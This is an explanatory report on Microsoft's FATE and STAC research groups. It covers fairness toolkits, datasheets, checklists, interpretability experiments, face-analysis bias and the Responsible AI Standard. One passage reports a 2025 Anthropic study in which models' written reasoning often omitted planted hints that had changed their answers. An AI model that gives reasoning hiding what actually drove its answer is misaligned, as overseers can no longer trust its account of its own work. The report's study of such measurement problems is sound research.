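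Developers can avoid the problem if they look for it. Agarwal and colleagues' mathematics allows other definitions of error, so a bank could count refusing a good borrower as worse than lending to a bad one. Fairlearn also supports a constraint that caps each group's error, which a team can't meet by making a better-off group worse off. Oracle changed its bias-reduction software in April 2024 to avoid solutions that level down, according to its *Release Notes*.

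When the number of places is fixed, as in many hiring and admissions decisions, one group can gain places only if another loses them. The objection is then weaker, because somebody does benefit, but it is still a good reason to publish each group's results along with the gap between them. Weerts and colleagues themselves write that no software can guarantee fairness, and that assessing a system may sometimes lead a team to argue against deploying it.

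### Datasheets and checklists

Many of the problems that practitioners described arise before anyone trains a model. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Gebru and colleagues including Wortman Vaughan, Wallach and Crawford, borrows an idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a sheet describing how each component performs. The creators of a dataset write answers to questions about its whole life:

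- Motivation: why did they create it, and who paid?
- Composition: what does each entry represent, what is missing, and does the data identify groups such as age or gender?
- Collection: how did they obtain the data, and did the people in it know and consent?
- Processing: how did they clean and label it, and did they keep the original?
- Uses: what have people used it for, and what should nobody use it for?
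- Distribution: who can have it, and on what terms?
- Maintenance: who will correct mistakes and answer questions?

A datasheet for the data behind ImpactPro, the hospital tool, could have included a warning against using cost as a measure of sickness, but the warning would have helped only if the developers had read and acted on it. Datasheets also depend on what their writers know. Practitioners later told researchers that data is especially hard to document when it arrives continuously, comes from another company or can't be viewed by the engineers who use it.

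Those comments come from *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), by Madaio, Stark, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach. Several organizations had already published checklists for ethical AI, most with little help from the people who would use them. Madaio and colleagues saw a warning in aviation, where pilots skipped or combined checklist items that seemed redundant, which contributed to crashes in the 1980s.

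The researchers worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to develop a fairness checklist. They began with 14 interviews about how teams dealt with fairness, and drafted the checklist at the same time. In two rounds of workshops, 38 people marked items as easy or difficult and suggested changes, and the researchers revised the checklist after each round. In the second round, participants also reacted to storyboards of good and bad ways a company might use the checklist.

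The practitioners wanted the list to fit the way they already worked, so it follows the stages of a product, from the first idea to updates after launch. Most items call for discussion instead of a yes or no. Under an early item, teams consider which groups the planned system could harm and how, and weigh those harms against the benefits. Under others, they consult affected people at every stage, which most of the practitioners thought would be difficult with their resources.

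The published version, Madaio, Stark and colleagues' *AI Fairness Checklist*, also warns against checking one characteristic at a time. Suppose a hiring tool selects 30 percent of Black women and of white men, but 70 percent of Black men and of white women, and the four groups are equal in size. The selection rate is 50 percent for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, so separate checks on race and gender would find no disparity.

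Many participants hoped that a formal process would protect people who raise concerns. One described having to be an "annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no set moment to speak up. But several feared that colleagues would tick the boxes and consider the job done, as had happened with checklists for software security. One participant worried that numerical targets would be easy to game, so Madaio and colleagues left them out. Without targets, the checklist is harder to game, but managers also have more trouble telling whether a team has done the work properly.

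The study shows what practitioners wanted from a checklist but doesn't test whether using one makes products fairer. Participants thought a checklist would achieve little unless senior managers made time for it. One said, "I get paid to go fast." A general list may also be too vague for a particular product. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, is a follow-up study of how practitioners adapt the checklist to their own work.

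### Tools for understanding models

Another group of tools helps people see how a model reaches its predictions, so that they can catch its mistakes. Some models are simple enough to read directly, and for others, separate software produces an explanation afterwards. Around 2020, members of FATE helped test whether either approach helps people in this way.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues including Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, reported experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used two facts about each apartment for some participants and eight for others. Some could see how the model weighed each fact, while others saw only its predictions.

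People who could see inside the model that used two facts were better at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. People who could see inside a model were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, for example on an apartment with an unusual layout. The researchers thought the extra numbers had probably distracted people from what was unusual about the apartment.

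These participants were members of the public, and experts might have done better. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists. They first interviewed six about common problems in their work, then planted such problems in American census data. For instance, they changed the age of some high earners to 38, which made the model predict unusually high incomes at that age.

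Eleven data scientists then examined the data and a trained model with one of two tools. One was a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate contribution from each input and can show each one as a graph. The other was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a more complex model's prediction.

On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, though they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only four questioned the spike at age 38. Another said that the explanation clearly showed it and that it "makes sense".

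Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the labels so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This group had less confidence in the model, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how ready they thought it was for use. About two thirds of all participants rated its readiness above neutral. For each type of chart, fewer than 6 percent could accurately explain what its scores meant.

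GAM users read the charts more accurately than SHAP users, but this result calls for some caution because three of the paper's authors had helped build the GAM software. The survey also had no real consequences, so participants may have examined the model less carefully than one they were responsible for. More experienced participants were less willing to deploy the model. Still, the participants had chosen this kind of work and had a tutorial to consult, so the results are a poor sign for less expert users.

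Both studies used models that make predictions from tables of data. Language models can also explain their answers in fluent prose. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that these explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In an earlier experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and others, 404 people answered medical questions. When the system used phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately.

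A written explanation may also leave out the real reason for an answer. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic put hints into test questions and examined cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. In those cases, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only about 25 percent of the time, and in DeepSeek R1's about 39 percent. A GAM's graphs can be confusing, but they show the calculation that produced the prediction.

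## How the research reaches Microsoft and the wider industry

Microsoft has openly built some of the group's research into its rules and products. In other cases, members of the group gave advice while outsiders pressed for the same change, so the group's influence is harder to judge. The best known of these cases involves Microsoft's face-analysis software.

### Face analysis

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested the gender-guessing software of Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rates were:

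| Software | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft's software had an overall error rate of only 6.3 percent, but darker-skinned women, who made up 21 percent of the people in the photographs, accounted for about 70 percent of its mistakes. Picture quality may have contributed, since the European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits, but the gap also appeared in the South African portraits, which were sharp and consistent. On those, the software misclassified 23.8 percent of darker-skinned women and made no mistakes on anyone else.

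Gebru worked at Microsoft Research in New York when the paper came out, but according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the study began in 2016 as Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT.

Microsoft first replied that it had already taken steps to improve accuracy, The New York Times (2018) reported. That June, Microsoft announced that it had cut error rates by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and by nine times for women overall. The product team had collected more varied data for training and testing and improved the classifier. Wallach described conversations with the team about how to detect bias, diversify the data and test the software before release. A manager on the team said that Wallach and her colleagues had given it "a more nuanced understanding of bias" and helped it build a better dataset.

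The group's advice is documented, although the product team did the engineering and bad publicity probably accounted for much of the urgency. The size of the improvement is less clear, because Microsoft didn't disclose its starting error rate or, as ID Tech Wire noted, the gaps that remained. If it started from the 10.7 percent error rate that Buolamwini and Gebru measured for all women, a ninefold cut would leave about 1.2 percent.

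Better accuracy still left open whether a company should sell software that guesses such things at all. In June 2022, Microsoft said it would retire features that infer a person's emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup (Microsoft, 2022). The company said new customers lost access immediately and existing customers had a year to stop using the features. It kept them for some accessibility uses, such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. Customers who wanted facial recognition now had to apply for it.

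Microsoft dropped emotion recognition partly because of doubts about its validity. Researchers have no agreed definition of emotions, and the link between a facial expression and a feeling may not hold across regions and groups of people. Jacobs and Wallach had raised the same kind of objection to other software, but Microsoft credited only unnamed "internal and external researchers". Hill (2022), in *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for 'Responsible A.I.'*, connected the decision to years of complaints from activists and academics. FATE may well have influenced the withdrawal, but the public record doesn't show that it did.

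### The Responsible AI Standard

The evidence that the group influenced the rules behind that decision is much better. The Responsible AI Standard is an internal policy that sets out what Microsoft's product teams must do before and after releasing an AI system. The company published the 27-page second version on the day it announced the face-analysis changes (Fortune, 2022).

Six months later Microsoft released a guide to the research that had influenced the Standard. It lists 22 works, and Wallach and Wortman Vaughan co-wrote six of them. For several of these, the company explained the connection:

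- Many items in the fairness checklist by Madaio and colleagues became requirements.
- Two of the fairness goals set out how to measure a system's performance separately for each group of people, the subject of a 2021 paper by Barocas, Wallach, Wortman Vaughan and others.
- The experiments on apartment prices and on data scientists showed that intuitions about what people will understand can be wrong. They influenced Microsoft's decision to make teams test whether people can interpret a system's output.
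- Datasheets are one of three methods the guide gives for documenting data. The other two came from outside the company.

Under the Standard's quality-of-service goal, Microsoft (2022) requires teams to identify groups that might get worse service, including groups defined by several characteristics, such as older Black women. The team then sets targets for the lowest acceptable performance and the largest acceptable gap between groups. Suppose a team building speech recognition chooses a minimum accuracy of 90 percent and a maximum gap of 5 points. If the system scores 97 percent for one group and 91 percent for another, both scores meet the minimum, but the 6-point gap is too large and the team has to reconsider the design.

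The team chooses its own targets, though, and it can attribute a remaining gap to "justifiable factors" such as background noise. It must then tell customers about the gap, but this goal doesn't forbid a release. The rule therefore mainly requires the team to look for problems and disclose them.

Another goal requires teams to document how well a model's inputs and outputs represent the concepts they stand for. This closely resembles Jacobs and Wallach's argument, but Microsoft's guide doesn't list their paper or *Gender Shades*. The company says the guide is incomplete, so these omissions prove little. Still, the resemblance is the only public evidence of a link between their paper and the goal.

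An outside academic study in March 2020 found that speech-to-text products across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white speakers. Microsoft responded by hiring a sociolinguist and trying to collect more varied speech. The company says the Standard records this approach.

The group's members had regular access to the people who make such rules. Wallach and Wortman Vaughan each co-chaired a working group of Aether, the company's advisory body on AI ethics. One working group covered fairness and the other interpretability (Microsoft's *Fairness and interpretability in AI*). Sarah Bird, one of FATE's founding researchers, contributed to the Standard and led Fairlearn's product development, according to Microsoft. She now leads a team that works on the trustworthiness of AI across the company.

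Bird also consulted the group about experiments on customers. In the mid-2010s she worked on contextual bandits, programs that learn by trying things out. A news site might show a cat lover a story about the Jacksonville Jaguars to see whether they click on it. Potential customers then suggested using the method for job interviews and insurance claims, where somebody could lose a job or a payout if an experiment failed. Bird asked whether experimenting was ethical in those settings, and discussions with FATE led to joint research on the history of experimental ethics. Microsoft doesn't say whether it turned a customer away or changed a product, so the story is evidence that the group gave advice but not that the advice had an effect.

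### Measuring the risks of generative AI

Some of Microsoft's work on measuring generative AI started in a product group and later moved into research. Chad Atalla built the first version of the risk measurement framework that the company used for the original release of Bing Chat, its GPT-4 chatbot. He did this before joining STAC, according to his Microsoft profile.

By 2024 STAC had a regular process, which Ray describes in *Measurement is the key to helping keep AI on track*, written for Microsoft. It might start with a customer complaining that an image generator shows only men as CEOs. Complaints like this also come from researchers, product and policy teams, and the company's red team, whose members attack systems to find weaknesses. STAC works with others to define the risk, including the different ways it might appear. A definition limited to CEOs, for example, would miss a system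 that shows women only in kitchens.

The team then labels the system's responses in simulated and real interactions and scores them to see whether the system performed acceptably. Other teams build a fix, and STAC measures again to find out whether it worked. Engineers use the detailed results to design the fix, and managers use them to help decide whether to release the system.

In 2023 the team applied this approach to disability. It worked with the staff of Microsoft's chief accessibility officer and talked to community leaders about how AI systems treat disabled people, then turned the findings into a definition it could measure. But Ray gives no scores from before or after a fix. Outsiders can't tell how much the process improves products or how often a bad result delays a release.

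Microsoft has automated part of this work and offers it to customers as Azure AI Studio safety evaluations. A generative model plays a user, for instance someone trying to get sexual content out of a chatbot. The tool then rates the chatbot's replies using written guidelines based on the definition of the risk, and combines the ratings into an overall score. Experts regularly check that its ratings match human ratings.

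Automation lets a company test far more conversations than people could read, but a simulated user may not behave like a real one. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) discusses an experiment in which AI agents' success rate on retail tasks varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers were also more polite and asked more questions than real ones. Microsoft's tool wasn't part of the experiment, but it has the same potential weakness. Checking the ratings against human ratings would not reveal it, because people can agree on how to rate a conversation even when it is unrealistic.

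### Use outside Microsoft

The accounting firm EY tried Fairlearn on a model for automated lending decisions. According to Microsoft, the model approved men and women at rates 15.3 percentage points apart, and EY's team used the toolkit to reduce the gap to 0.43 points with no loss of overall accuracy. This was a pilot, and Microsoft publicized it while promoting its own cloud service. The company didn't say whether the gap narrowed because more women got loans or because fewer men did.

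The idea behind datasheets has spread to other kinds of documentation. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues at Google later proposed model cards, which describe a trained model's behaviour, intended uses and limits.

The measurement framework has attracted interest at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement laboratory. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing an AI system's results as a tree instead of a single score. Suppose one branch has results of 1 and 3, and another has 2 and 2. If each level takes the average of the level below, both branches and the whole system score 2. If each level takes the maximum, the branches score 3 and 2, and the system scores 3. The tree shows readers which rule produced the final number.

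Greenberg and colleagues recommend the framework of Wallach and colleagues as one way to check that each branch of their tree measures what it should. They devised the tree themselves. Their paper is research by NIST staff, not a NIST standard, and companies don't have to follow it.

Truong, Johnson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built on the group's work in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026). They wanted to test chatbots that social workers in American schools use to prepare questions for teachers. They started with a 2024 paper by Chouldechova and colleagues, which applies the idea of explicit definition to the test data as well as to the concept being tested. They divided three of that paper's components (who uses the system, what the test measures and what each test item looks like) into eight fields for experts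 to fill in.

Six social workers helped refine the answers. A language model then used the answers to write test prompts, such as a description of a child who keeps biting classmates. In a separate comparison, six experts from the organization read five of these prompts and five from a simpler method, and consistently found the first set more realistic. The study is small and covers one organization, but it shows that people outside Microsoft can turn the group's abstract advice into a working procedure.

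Citations alone would overstate the group's influence. Caban, for example, cites Jacobs and Wallach as background but then builds a different model, which multiplies the validity of three stages of an evaluation. If the stages keep 70, 80 and 75 percent of the valid signal, only 42 percent is left at the end.

### Why practitioners leave published tests unused

Members of FATE and STAC have studied why research on representational harm often fails to reach practitioners. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025), Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose jobs included evaluating systems built on large language models. Six worked at big technology companies, three at AI startups, two at large companies in other industries and one at a nonprofit. The hour-long interviews, held in the summer of 2024, covered which public datasets,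 benchmarks and other instruments the participants had considered and what had gone wrong.

The participants knew about many instruments, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, but no more than two of them used any one instrument. All 12 had rejected at least one because they doubted that it was valid or that it suited their product. One had examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained words about gender. Another needed tests for conversations at work, which differ from casual chat. Half were uncomfortable using any public benchmark because the answers might be in a model's training data.

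Even a valid score could be hard to use. One participant asked, "when will this number become problematic?" Some gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. Few considered whether an instrument gave consistent results, perhaps because they had already rejected it for other reasons.

Other obstacles were unrelated to an instrument's quality. Some participants couldn't send customers' data to an outside tool, and others lacked a licence for the dataset or the time to look for one. One company wanted about 30 test cases that must never fail, and a benchmark with thousands of items doesn't show which 30 to choose. Several participants had less incentive to measure representational harms than other problems, such as poor quality of service.

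Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers publish the definition behind each instrument, explain what high and low scores mean, and build instruments from parts that users can change. These changes would help with validity and fit, and a tool that runs on a company's own computers could ease security worries, but neither would do much if a manager doesn't want the harm measured.

The interviews can't show how common these problems are. The researchers emailed 73 practitioners they didn't know and interviewed only one of them, so most participants came through personal contacts, social media or referrals. People who had struggled with the instruments were probably more willing to talk. All the interviews were in English, and practitioners working in less common languages may have even fewer instruments.

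A later study, *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), found similar frustration in interviews with 19 practitioners, most of whom were building products on top of existing models. Many collected evaluation results but couldn't use them to make improvements, because they couldn't tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the search system that supplied documents or the model itself. The researchers conclude that teams need new frameworks less than they need help organizing the informal checks they already do. This challenges STAC's approach of starting from a careful definition, because a precise definition of stereotyping lets a team identify what went wrong but not which component to repair.

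Van der Maden and colleagues also summarize a study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Only 36.3 percent of the teams had proper evaluation mechanisms for products that use language models, and 46.5 percent chose their metrics ad hoc. The Standard requires a documented evaluation plan, but this rule, which FATE helped to shape, doesn't guarantee good measurement even inside the company.

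### Independence from the company

Critics of company-funded ethics research usually object that the company decides whom to hire, what data researchers can see and how long their team lasts. Researchers may avoid the most damaging questions without being told to, and their reputation can make the company look more careful than it is.

In March 2023, Schiffer and Newton reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that the company had eliminated Ethics and Society, a team in its AI organization that helped product developers apply the company's principles. The cut was part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees. The team once had 30 members but had already shrunk to seven, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*. Current and former employees said that Microsoft now had no dedicated team for this work, even as it rushed to release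 AI tools to the public.

Meyer (2023) reported in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* that Microsoft praised the Ethics and Society team's "trailblazing work". Microsoft also said its overall investment in responsible AI was growing, and it kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules. FATE was a separate group and survived, as did STAC. But research and rules need people who can apply them to a particular product. STAC does some of this work for measurement. It is unclear whether STAC and other teams took over what Ethics and Society did.

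Defenders of the group can point to published work that made Microsoft look bad. A paper that Gebru published under her Microsoft affiliation reported that the company's software failed on one in five darker-skinned women. Kaur and colleagues showed that data scientists overtrusted charts from software that some of the same researchers had helped build. Microsoft then credited that study with influencing the Standard, although the Standard also recommends the company's own toolkit for explaining models. Insiders can also do things that outsiders can't, such as advising a product team before release.

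These examples show that Microsoft has tolerated some criticism, but published papers can't show which projects researchers never proposed or managers discouraged. *Gender Shades* is also weaker evidence of independence than it appears, because the project began at MIT. For both facial analysis and speech recognition, Microsoft announced improvements after people outside the company had measured and published its failures. The group's advice probably improved the fixes, but it was no substitute for outside critics.
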